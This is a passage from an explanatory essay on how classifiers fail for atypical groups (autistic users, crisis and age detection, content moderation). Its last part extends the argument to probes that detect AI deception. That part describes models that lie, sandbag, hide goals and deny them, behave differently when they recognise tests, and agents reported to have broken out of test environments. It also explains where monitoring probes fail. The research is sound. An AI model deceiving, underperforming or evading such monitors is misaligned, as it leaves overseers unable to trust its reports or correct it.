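*Clinical correlates of errors in machine-learning diagnostic model of autism spectrum disorder* (2025) reports a similar experiment with the Social Responsiveness Scale, a questionnaire about autistic traits. The researchers trained models on two cohorts in Taiwan. The clinical cohort had 1,203 autistic and 1,182 non-autistic participants. The community cohort had 3,332 participants, of whom 35 were autistic. They also trained a model on the community cohort and tested it on the clinical one. The positive predictive values below can be calculated from the other figures.

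| Trained on | Tested on | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Clinical | 0.91–0.95 | 0.93–0.94 | 93–94% |
| Community | Community | 0.91–1.00 | 0.89–0.96 | 8–21% |
| Community | Clinical | 0.65 | 0.95 | 93% |

The community-trained model missed about 420 of the 1,203 autistic people in the clinical cohort. A positive result was still far more likely to be right in the clinical cohort than in the community, because half of the clinical cohort was autistic. A clinic that looked only at positive predictive value would therefore judge the test to be excellent.

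Chance explains some of the fall in sensitivity but not all of it. In the community cohort, the model detected 32 of 35 autistic people, a sensitivity of 0.91 (95% interval 0.78 to 0.97). In the clinical cohort, its sensitivity was 0.65 (95% interval about 0.62 to 0.68). Having at most 35 examples of how autistic people answer the questionnaire also limited what the model could learn.

Label shift can't explain the fall either, since it leaves sensitivity alone. The autistic people in the two cohorts must have answered differently.

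Autistic people the models missed tended to have fewer behavioural symptoms. Those the community-trained model missed also had higher IQs, more aggressive behaviour, and fewer social and attention problems. Non-autistic people the models misclassified as autistic had more behavioural symptoms than other non-autistic people and were more likely to have ADHD.

#### Spectrum bias

Doctors call this kind of problem spectrum bias. In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein argued that many diagnostic tests had disappointed because the first studies included too narrow a range of patients. A test that only has to tell very ill people from healthy ones will look more accurate than it does in a clinic, where some patients have mild disease and others have a different illness with similar symptoms.

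Suppose a questionnaire detects 95% of autistic people with pronounced traits and 50% of those with subtle ones. Its overall sensitivity depends on who is in the sample:

nine in ten have pronounced traits: 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 50% = 90.5%

one in three has pronounced traits: 0.33 × 95% + 0.67 × 50% = 65%

Nobody answers differently in the second sample, and the test has not changed. The fall in these invented numbers is close to the one in Taiwan, but the real fall may have happened another way. A test more often loses sensitivity when it moves from a clinic to the community, where cases tend to be milder, but here sensitivity was lower in the clinic. Unusually clear traits among the 35 autistic people in the community cohort could explain this. Differences in how the two cohorts were recruited or diagnosed could also have contributed.

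Specificity has the same weakness. Both models made more mistakes on non-autistic people with ADHD, so a specificity of 0.95 measured on a mixed group may be too high an estimate for a clinic whose main task is to tell autism from ADHD.

In terms of dataset shift, spectrum bias is a presentation shift caused by a different mix of people within the same label. It also affects detectors that are merely used on autistic people. If a company tests its disengagement detector on autistic university students and reports a specificity of 85%, the figure may be correct for them but much too high for autistic children who speak little. A table of results should therefore describe the people in its "autistic" row, including their age, language ability and other diagnoses.

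### The detectors compared

The last column gives the likeliest type of shift on present evidence. Only the rows about text compare two groups of people directly.

| Detector | People tested | Result | Main confound | Likely shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written text (GPT-2 detector) | Likely-autistic and other Reddit authors | False positives 1.9% and 1.5%; at equal length, 1.7% and 1.2% | Forum used to infer autism; different topics | Presentation, small |
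| Machine-written text (seven detectors, 2023) | Non-native exam candidates and American schoolchildren | False positives 61.3% and 5.1% | Age and type of essay | Presentation |
| Machine-written text (GPTZero, admissions essays) | International and domestic applicants | No evidence of a gap in false positives | One programme; no results for autistic applicants | Label, from real use of AI |
| Emotion from faces | Autistic children with a robot | Balanced accuracy 0.18, where 0.17 is chance | No neurotypical children; doubtful labels | Presentation plausible |
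| Communicative movement | Children with rare genetic syndromes | Loss not measured | Skeletons omit face and voice | Presentation plausible |
| Autism from voice | Children doing new tasks or speaking another language | Worse on new tasks; failure across languages | Small samples and recording conditions | Presentation, from task and language |
| Autism from a questionnaire | Community model used on a clinical cohort | Sensitivity from 0.91–1.00 to 0.65; specificity 0.95 | Only 35 autistic people in the community cohort | Presentation, from a different mix of cases |

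## What safety evaluations of AI models report

Companies that run chatbots also infer things about users from what they type, such as whether someone is in a suicidal crisis, is under 18 or intends to hurt someone. When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes how they tested it and what risks they found. They tend to break their safety results down by type of harm. Some tests cover users under 18 separately, but none of the results described below covers neurodivergent users separately.

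### Results by type of harm

A typical example is OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for two models that the company added to ChatGPT in August. OpenAI tested them on eight kinds of difficult request and measured the share of replies that broke none of its rules. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.997 on non-violent crime and 0.765 on gore. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, so errors were more common than in ordinary use.

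Separate scores can reveal changes that an overall comparison hides. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did about as well overall as its predecessor, but in longer conversations it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has separate sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November card for their successors still has a section on safeguards and harmlessness.

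Safety scores can differ greatly between types of harm. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested commercial models with 25 prompts for each of ten safety policies, using a tool made by Contreras's own company. The average score was 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. Developers who publish results by type of request have already accepted that an average can hide a failure, but they seldom break results down by type of user.

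Public benchmarks average their results more. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons that gives each chatbot an overall grade, from Poor to Excellent, and a grade for each of 12 hazards. Version 1.0 covers only American English, and each test is one prompt and one reply.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) averages the results of five existing benchmarks into one score for each of 24 models. Each benchmark has equal weight, so one with 100 prompts counts as much as one with 58,492 questions. Another of the five, XSTest, tests both whether a model refuses harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and whether it helps with harmful requests.

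| Evaluation | By type of harm | By language | By user group | Overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card | Yes | No | Under-18s, in separate tests | No |
| Contreras | Yes, ten policies | No | No | Average for each model |
| AILuminate 1.0 | Yes, 12 hazards | No, American English only | No | Grade |
| HELM Safety | Partly, by benchmark | No | No | Average of five benchmarks |

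### Groups in the question and groups of users

Many developers test for bias with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), the largest of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety. Each question describes a short scene with people from two groups. In an example from Kaiyom and colleagues, a Christian and a Muslim both run from a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The benchmark swaps the groups to test whether the model relies on stereotypes.

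In a test like this, evaluators could describe an autistic employee and a colleague, and ask the model which of them made a mistake. This would measure what the model assumes about autistic people, but not how well it understands an autistic person who is typing to it, because the evaluators wrote all the questions. A model could answer every question correctly and still misread an autistic person's blunt message as hostile. To detect such misreadings, evaluators would need messages written by autistic people, just as researchers needed recordings of Black and white speakers to find the gap in speech recognition.

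OpenAI's tests for users under 18 come closer to evaluation by subgroup. OpenAI introduced them in the August card because some harms may be more severe for teenagers, and it applies stricter rules to teenagers on subjects such as eating disorders and romantic roleplay. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm in these tests and 0.934 in the general ones. These scores don't establish that the model is safer for teenagers than for adults, because the prompts and the rules both differ. To compare the two groups, OpenAI would have to give the model matched conversations and score them by the same rules.

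The tests may also be small. On the eating disorder test for under-18s, the previous ChatGPT model scored 0.635 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.808, yet OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences in this set of tests. If that statement covers the eating disorder test, and each conversation counted once, the test contained fewer than about 50 conversations. Dividing them again by diagnosis would leave almost none in some groups.

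### Advice that is safe for one person and not for another

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, divided their results by type of user. They argue that universal tests miss harms that depend on who follows the advice. For instance, advice to pay off a debt quickly might suit someone with savings but leave someone else unable to buy medicine.

The researchers collected posts from Reddit, had a language model turn them into general questions about health and money, and chose six questions for each of eight topics. Professionals with experience in health care or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on debt, isolation, chronic illness and access to resources. The most vulnerable clients had several problems at once. The researchers kept three profiles for each vulnerability level in each topic, or 72 in total.

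In the first experiment, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the user. OpenAI's o3 then scored the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards. It scored the same answers both for a generic user and for the people in the profiles.

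| Person the answer was rated for | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Generic user | About 5 (safe) | About 5 |
| Low vulnerability | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium vulnerability | About 4 (moderately safe) | About 5 |
| High vulnerability | About 3 (somewhat unsafe) | About 3 |

The pattern was similar for all three chatbots. It is a form of outcome shift, in which the same input leads to a different outcome in another group. The chatbots couldn't identify who was asking, so they did not treat vulnerable people differently, but the same answer was more dangerous for some of the people who might receive it.

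#### When users describe their situation

Real users may often tell a chatbot something about themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question, such as the person's income or debt. They chose the facts using two rankings. For each topic, ten professionals ranked 14 facts by their importance for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked the same facts by how likely they would be to mention them.

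For highly vulnerable users, the safety score rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about one point below the score from a judge who knew nothing about the user. The choice of ranking made no significant difference, probably because the two lists were similar. On average, they shared 4.5 of their top five facts for health topics and 3.75 for financial ones.

The rankings show what people say they would disclose, which may differ from what they actually disclose. The study also covered only single questions. A real user might reveal more as the conversation went on, or the chatbot might remember something from an earlier conversation.

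#### How much the scores can show

The study's main weakness is that it used an AI judge to score the answers. Kempermann and colleagues did not compare the judge's scores with those of human experts, and they caution that the size of the gap depends on the judge, its instructions and the scale. They take the similar results across chatbots and subjects as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable. But a judge that marked down any answer to a person in difficulty would produce the same pattern.

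Lower scores for the most vulnerable clients are also partly a result of the design, because the professionals created the profiles by considering what risks unsafe advice would pose to each client. The experiment does add evidence that a judge who doesn't know the user can rate an answer as safe when it is unsafe for some users. Having doctors and financial advisers rate a sample of answers would show whether the two-point drop is realistic.

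The study groups people by level of vulnerability, not by diagnosis. A neurotypical person with debts and a chronic illness could be in the highest group, and an autistic person with a secure job and close friends in the lowest. The study therefore can't show whether chatbots fail neurodivergent users. It does support the view that diagnosis may be the wrong way to group people, because an evaluator can group them by the circumstances that make an error harmful.

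### Detecting a crisis

A chatbot has to recognise that someone is in crisis before it can respond well, but system cards usually report a single score for both steps. The mental-health test in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* uses conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and checks whether the reply breaks any rules. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic, so readers can't use them to estimate how common such errors are among ordinary users.

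Newer tests simulate whole conversations with a difficult user and measure the share of the chatbot's messages that follow the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.981 on mental health, 0.961 on emotional reliance and 0.901 on self-harm. The self-harm score was a statistically significant drop from the previous model's 0.967, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model with real users.

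These scores are averages over messages. If every conversation had ten replies, a score of 0.90 could mean one bad reply in each conversation, or ten bad replies in one conversation out of ten and none in the rest. The second case would be more worrying if the all-bad conversations tended to involve the same kind of user.

The score also doesn't count false alarms. A chatbot that treated every sad remark as an emergency would break no rule about self-harm, so its score would not fall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) partly addresses this by also measuring how often the model helps with legitimate requests on sensitive subjects. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and was less likely to refuse harmless ones, but this result still covers all requests together.

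Presentation shift is plausible here. An autistic person with alexithymia (difficulty identifying their own emotions) might describe a suicidal plan in a flat, factual way, and a classifier that relied on emotional words would miss it. Another autistic user might ask detailed questions about death out of interest and set off a false alarm. There is no direct evidence for either possibility, and the August card gives no separate mental-health results for neurodivergent users.

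Even a small difference in specificity would matter because crises are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% in two groups, but a specificity of 99% in one and 97% in the other. (These figures are invented.)

| Per 100,000 conversations | Specificity 99% | Specificity 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Crises detected | 90 | 90 |
| Crises missed | 10 | 10 |
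| False alarms | 999 | 2,997 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 3% |

People in the second group would get three times as many false alarms, and each one might interrupt an ordinary conversation with advice to seek help. If that group were small, the classifier's overall accuracy would be about 99%.

### Predicting a user's age

OpenAI applies its rules for teenagers to anyone it knows or predicts to be under 18. It ran GPT-6 Astra's tests for under-18s with those protections switched on, so the scores measure performance after the system has correctly identified a teenager. They do not cover teenagers the system misclassifies as adults, or adults it misclassifies as teenagers.

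A complete evaluation would also report the age predictor's sensitivity and specificity. If it recognised 90% of teenagers overall but only 70% of autistic teenagers, 30% of autistic teenagers would miss the extra protections, however well the model scored when those protections were on. Adults mistaken for teenagers would face restrictions. A predictor that relied on vocabulary or favourite subjects could make both mistakes more often with people whose writing or interests are unusual for their age. The August card reports scores for the models' replies to teenagers, but no error rates for the age prediction.

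### Moderating what people write

Content moderation classifiers decide whether a message breaks a platform's rules, and developers publish more about their accuracy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download. A platform supplies a written policy, and the model decides whether a text violates it.

On a set of examples that OpenAI had released in 2022, both versions had an F1 score of 82.9%. On ToxicChat, which consists of messages that people sent to a chatbot, they scored 79.3% and 79.9%. F1 combines precision and recall, so very different detectors can have the same score:

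| Per 1,000 harmful messages | Cautious moderator | Strict moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 95% | 73.5% |
| Recall | 73.5% | 95% |
| Harmful messages missed | 265 | 50 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 39 | 343 |
| F1 | 83% | 83% |

The strict moderator flags almost nine times as many harmless messages. F1 also excludes the harmless messages that the moderator correctly leaves alone, so a reader can't use it to calculate specificity or how often a platform would wrongly accuse its users.

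OpenAI also tested the models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger model was right 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. This is a hard test, but its scores don't distinguish false alarms from missed violations.

The report includes results by language and for BBQ. On general-knowledge questions in 14 languages, the larger version averaged between 78.1% and 80.9%, depending on how long it reasoned. OpenAI says this measures the model as a chatbot and doesn't directly assess its work as a moderator. The BBQ scores concern groups mentioned in the questions. OpenAI gives no moderation results by characteristics of the writer, such as language, age or disability.

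#### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

Hu, in *Safety-Flag* (2026), tested how much overall accuracy can conceal. Hu combined items from seven safety benchmarks into one test with about 1,400 examples, half of them harmful, and had each model decide whether to flag them. These are six of the 13 models:

| Model | Accuracy | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% |
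| gpt-5.4-mini | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Llama and OLMo differed most. Llama flagged nearly everything, while OLMo missed more than half of the harmful items. Both had accuracy low enough for a buyer to see a problem. Gemma and gpt-4.1-mini are more instructive because their accuracy differed by only two points, yet Gemma flagged almost five times as many harmless items and gpt-4.1-mini missed more than three times as many harmful ones.

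Hu used equal numbers of harmful and harmless items so that a model could not do well by flagging everything. On real platforms, a much smaller share of messages is harmful. If 1% of messages were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, Gemma's accuracy would fall to 73% and gpt-4.1-mini's would rise to 94%. Only 3% of Gemma's flags would be correct, compared with 12% of gpt-4.1-mini's. The real figures would probably be better, since some of the harmless items were chosen to look harmful. Most of the models are small, so their error rates are weak evidence of how the best moderators now in use perform.

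One moderator could also be equally accurate for two groups of writers while making opposite errors on them, like version 2 of the disengagement detector. This can't be tested with Hu's data because, although the benchmarks include harmless statements that mention particular groups, the results are not divided by who wrote the statements.

Human review is a common safeguard against such errors, but Hu's results suggest it helps only in part. If people checked the half of the items that a model was least sure about, the average error rate on the other half would be 15%, compared with 26% across all items. But the models were overconfident. Their average confidence was 94%, and they were right 74% of the time. If a moderation model misjudged an autistic person's way of writing with high confidence, nobody would review the message.

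### Reasons for not reporting by diagnosis, and replies

A developer might cite privacy as one reason not to report results separately for autistic users. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often disallowed content would appear in ordinary use by replaying conversations from which it had removed identifying details. Guessing which of those users were autistic would create sensitive health data about people who had never agreed to it.

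However, evaluators don't need diagnoses for all their users. They can recruit people who say they are autistic or have ADHD and pay them to use the chatbot, as Barocas and colleagues recommend for other groups. Kempermann and colleagues suggest asking people to donate their conversations, though donors may not be typical. They also point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to data from the largest platforms and search engines. As of their 2025 paper, ChatGPT had not yet been classed as either.

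A developer could also object that many neurodivergent people have no diagnosis. Including them in the comparison group would hardly change its error rate, but the error rate for diagnosed people may not apply to them. Evaluators could partly address this by asking all participants about traits that might affect the classifier's results, such as difficulty naming emotions.

The rarity of crises is a stronger reason. An evaluator would need about 200 crisis conversations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in sensitivity between 90% in one group and 80% in the other. If one conversation in 1,000 involved a crisis and one user in 127 was autistic, a random sample would need about 25 million conversations to include 200 from autistic people in crisis.

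False alarms are much easier to study than missed crises, because they occur in ordinary conversations. About 760 people per group, with one conversation each, would be enough to distinguish a false positive rate of 1% from one of 3%. To study missed crises, evaluators could look for cases instead of sampling at random. For example, people who have recovered from a crisis might agree to share what they wrote at the time. Developers could also simulate autistic users, as they already simulate users in distress, but they would first have to check the simulations against real conversations, because a language model might imitate a stereotype of autism.

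Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that covering every group and situation would still be impossible, and suggest starting with highly vulnerable people in situations where bad advice would do the most harm.

### The figure that would settle the question

For a crisis classifier, the most useful figure would be the difference in false positive rate between autistic users and other users, measured at the threshold the company actually uses. Both groups would discuss the same subjects with the chatbot and say afterwards whether they had been in crisis, because an annotator who read only the transcript might misunderstand it in the same way as the classifier. People with ADHD and people with intellectual disabilities would need their own figures.

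With 1,000 people in each group and a false positive rate of about 1% in both, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 0.9 percentage points either way. A difference close to zero would rule out a large failure of this kind that is not visible in the overall rate, at least among people like the participants. Rates of 1% and 10% would be clear evidence of such a failure.

The company would also have to publish the difference between the groups in the rate of missed crises, since a classifier that never raised an alarm would have no false positives in either group. With 200 crisis conversations per group and a sensitivity of about 90% in both, the confidence interval for that difference would extend about six points either way. That is too wide to rule out a small gap, but narrow enough to detect a drop in one group's sensitivity from 90% to 70%.

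## Whether the comparison carries over to detectors of misbehaviour by AI

Developers also want behaviour detectors for AI models, mainly to find out whether a model is deceiving someone. Researchers can easily produce training examples by telling a model to lie, but they worry most about models that deceive people without being told to. A detector trained on instructed lies could fail on uninstructed deception, just as one trained on neurotypical people could fail on autistic people, because the same state may show itself differently.

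The comparison carries over well to kinds of lie that researchers can produce. Detectors do worse on unfamiliar kinds, and separate results for each kind show the drop in performance. The comparison does not carry over to deception that an AI was not instructed to carry out, because researchers have no agreed examples of it on which to test a detector.

### The comparison item by item

| | Detectors for people | Detectors for AI deception |
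|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Neurotypical people | Simple statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest |
| Intended use | Autistic people and other atypical populations | Models that deceive without an instruction |
| Behaviour (*X*) | Gaze, facial movement, writing | The model's text or internal activity |
| State or act (*Y*) | Disengagement, emotion, machine authorship | Deception |
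| Group (*A*) | Diagnosis, or a trait such as masking | Type of deception, or situation |
| Usual label | Annotator's opinion, instruction or record | The instruction, or what the model says in other contexts |
| Missing results | People nobody recruited | Deception nobody can label with confidence |

### How an instruction-pair probe works

Many of these detectors are probes, small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers that the network computes while it processes text. Goldowsky-Dill and others introduced the instruction-pair probe in 2025, and Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used it as their baseline. Building one takes four steps:

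1. Researchers collect about 200 short factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. They insert each statement as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to play an honest person and once after an instruction to play a dishonest one.
3. They record the activations at one layer of the network for each token (a word or part of a word). They leave out the last five tokens, so that the probe can't use whether the statement turns out to be true.
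4. They fit a logistic regression that predicts from the activations which instruction the model received.

For a new reply, the probe then computes

P(dishonest instruction) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

where *h* is the average activation over the reply, and *w* and *b* are the weights and constant from the regression.

The probe never sees a lie of the model's own during training, because the researchers supplied every statement. The label records only the instruction, much as the label on a posed photograph records the emotion that someone asked for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often such a label would match the facts if the model wrote its own replies and received both instructions equally often:

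agreement = ½ × [(1 − share of lies when told to be honest) + share of lies when told to deceive]

If a model lied 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 65% of the time under the dishonest one, the label would be right for 80% of replies.

### What results by type of deception reveal

Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten datasets of replies by Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. When they trained a probe on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest, its AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The standard instruction-pair probe, trained on simple facts, averaged 0.689. These are five of the ten datasets:

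| What the model does | Standard probe | Best probe for that dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Convinces a user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writes disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeats a lie about a known fact when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Underperforms on purpose in a test of its abilities | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies about a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

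The detector is excellent on the top row and worse than guessing on the bottom row, where it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Judged by the mean alone, it looks mediocre. The bottom row's dataset has about 200 examples, which gives a margin of error of about 0.08, so chance can't explain an AUC of 0.374. Label shift can't explain it either, because AUC doesn't depend on the base rate. Presentation shift is the most likely explanation.

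Choosing one better probe for all ten datasets raised the mean only to 0.721. The researchers got the 0.797 by picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, from a set aimed at 16 types of deception. This overstates the method's performance, especially on the smallest dataset, which has 54 examples. But part of the gain is real. When the researchers picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new datasets in which they knew the type of deception beforehand, and the matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of 16.

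#### What the probe responds to

Some of the standard probe's errors came from scenarios in which the model's role called for a lie. In one, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and admitted a fault in an aircraft, and the probe flagged this honest answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to whether a reply departs from what the role requires.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) supports this with experiments on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers collected true answers from the model as an ordinary assistant and false ones from it in roles such as a flat-earther. An instruction-pair probe separated the two with an AUC of 0.862, but the role alone was enough to identify the false answers. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same role prompt, the AUC fell to 0.438. They then wrote questions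 whose correct answer broke a formatting instruction while the wrong answer obeyed it, and the AUC fell to 0.170 because the probe was largely detecting disobedience.

They fixed this by adding training examples in which the model can answer correctly only by disobeying an instruction. Their new probe scored 0.976 with a shared role prompt and 1.000 on the formatting test. They had designed its training data around the faults they were testing for, and expect other faults to remain.

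#### A threshold that no longer fits

A probe can rank lies above honest replies fairly well and still miss nearly all the lies at a given threshold. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested probes on 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. These models have a hidden habit, such as inventing citations, and deny it when asked. For an instruction-pair probe, median AUC fell from 0.91 on prompted lies to 0.75 on these denials, while median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.50 is chance. The researchers had set the threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests. A probe that caught 5% of lies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest replies would have a balanced accuracy of 0.52.

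*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, where a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. An instruction-pair probe that read one layer of Llama had an AUC of 0.12 on these lies. A similar probe at the middle layer ranked them well but flagged none of them at the standard threshold. A table of results by type therefore needs sensitivity and specificity as well as AUC, as a table of results for groups of people does.

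#### Types that hide the failure

An evaluator who divided lies by topic could miss all of this. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The test used only 12 facts per topic and a very small model, but Natarajan and colleagues also found that topic mattered little. The wording of the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in their probes' performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of training facts.

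Grouping test results by topic can miss a detector's errors, just as grouping them by diagnosis can when the diagnosis doesn't match the behaviour causing the errors. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including scientific, logical and ethical truths. But the same probes scored about 0.55 when the model abandoned its original answer, right or wrong, to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

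### Whether broader training data help

Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all their kinds of truth and lie together. It did about as well on each kind as the best specialised probe, so the activations contained a usable signal that narrower training had missed. This corresponds to adding autistic people to a training set, and neither shows how well a detector works on a group that is still missing.

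In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested probes on data less similar to their training data. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks, labelled by whether the model states something it believes to be false. Most were artificial conversations in which the false statement contradicts something earlier in the text. They tested the probes on AI agents doing computer tasks, with some agents instructed to pursue a hidden second task. Performance kept improving as training data increased, up to the full set of about 153,000 transcripts. The best probes reached AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, slightly above the best monitors that read only the agents' visible actions.

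Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on eight model organisms that deny having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 for the others. This is much better than the earlier result, but the data may not explain all of the improvement, because Hollinsworth and colleagues also used more complex probes and followed each denial with a question about whether it was truthful. The model's own probabilities for "yes" and "no" as answers to that question worked about as well as the best probe, with a median AUC of 0.913.

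Training a detector on more examples of one type of lie can make it slightly worse at detecting other types. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes only on instructed lies. With the most data and full access to activations, the average AUC was 0.99 on new lies of that type and 0.67 on other types. For probes that read activations, extra data lowered the score on other types by about 0.02 on average.

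The variety of the training data therefore seems to matter more than the amount, though neither study isolates the effect of variety. Hollinsworth and colleagues drew on all 28 families at every dataset size, so their experiment varied the amount of data but not its variety. A direct test would keep the number of transcripts fixed and vary the number of families.

### The row that nobody can fill

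A school that has no results for autistic learners can recruit some. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers can't yet do the equivalent for strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A detector's error rate on such cases is unknown until someone has examples with trustworthy labels. They identify three obstacles:

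- *Strategy can look like reflex.* A poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think, while an opossum plays dead by instinct. A model that developers have trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like the opossum.
- *Role-play can look like deceit.* One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who must reassure the president after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and voice, as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.
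- *A prompt can change what the model believes.* When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it kept saying so and was hard to persuade otherwise. An evaluator who compared this with its usual answer would record a lie, but the model may have been sincere.

Neurotypical annotators can misread autistic people too, but researchers can often check the annotations by asking those people what they felt or testing what they learned. A language model's answers about itself are a less useful check because its apparent beliefs change easily with context.

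#### The workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways round these obstacles and think that none is sufficient.

Researchers could look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this, which allowed them to build a large dataset. This approach excludes statements that are true but misleading, and someone still has to establish what the model believes. The organism with the AUC of 0.63 secretly underperforms at mathematics. The AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of this behaviour, so Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that, without one, the model may not believe that it underperforms when asked. They checked this explanation with a different tool for interpreting activations, and it may be right. But if evaluators doubt a label only when the detector disagrees with it, the measured error rate will be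 too low.

The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can also supply labels. Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the reasoning mentioned the hidden belief. This selection favoured a language model that read the reasoning, which reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Such a test set also omits deception that a model never writes down, much as a gaze study omits people whose eyes the software can't find. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity. Proving that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies they can already detect somehow.

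Researchers who train a known belief into a model still have to check that the training worked. Cooney and colleagues checked this indirectly in models trained to believe that the user is a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing it. They set tasks such as translating the user's words into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. Their two versions acted on the trained belief in 60% and 78% of cases on average, compared with 49% for the best earlier model. The tasks didn't always require the belief, so even a perfect model would have scored below 100%.

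Cases from real use avoid artificial prompts. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of the time never deceived strategically in natural settings. There are now more possible cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke out of test environments and tried to mislead people. Labelling these cases requires investigating why the agent acted as it did, which outsiders have had little opportunity to do. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation of OpenAI agents' breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. They had six days and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved.

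The remaining option is to hope that detectors trained on simple lies will also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues say that nobody can currently test whether they will, but don't claim that they will fail. The results on hidden goals make the hope more reasonable, although researchers had trained those models to deny their goals.

### Other differences

#### Nobody knows the groups beforehand

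Nobody has a list of the ways in which future models might deceive, whereas learners can say whether they are autistic. Natarajan and colleagues took their 16 types from a 1991 book that classifies human deception. The types fell into only four clusters when grouped by the probes' scores. The scores for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and three other types were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.85. Human categories may therefore separate cases that are similar inside the model and combine cases that differ. The methods that search automatically for groups on which a detector performs poorly could help, but they can find only groups that appear in the test data.

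#### A model may recognise the test

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a probe could distinguish test prompts from ordinary use in all six models examined, with an AUC above 0.7. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, every row of a results table may show behaviour that is better than its behaviour in use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

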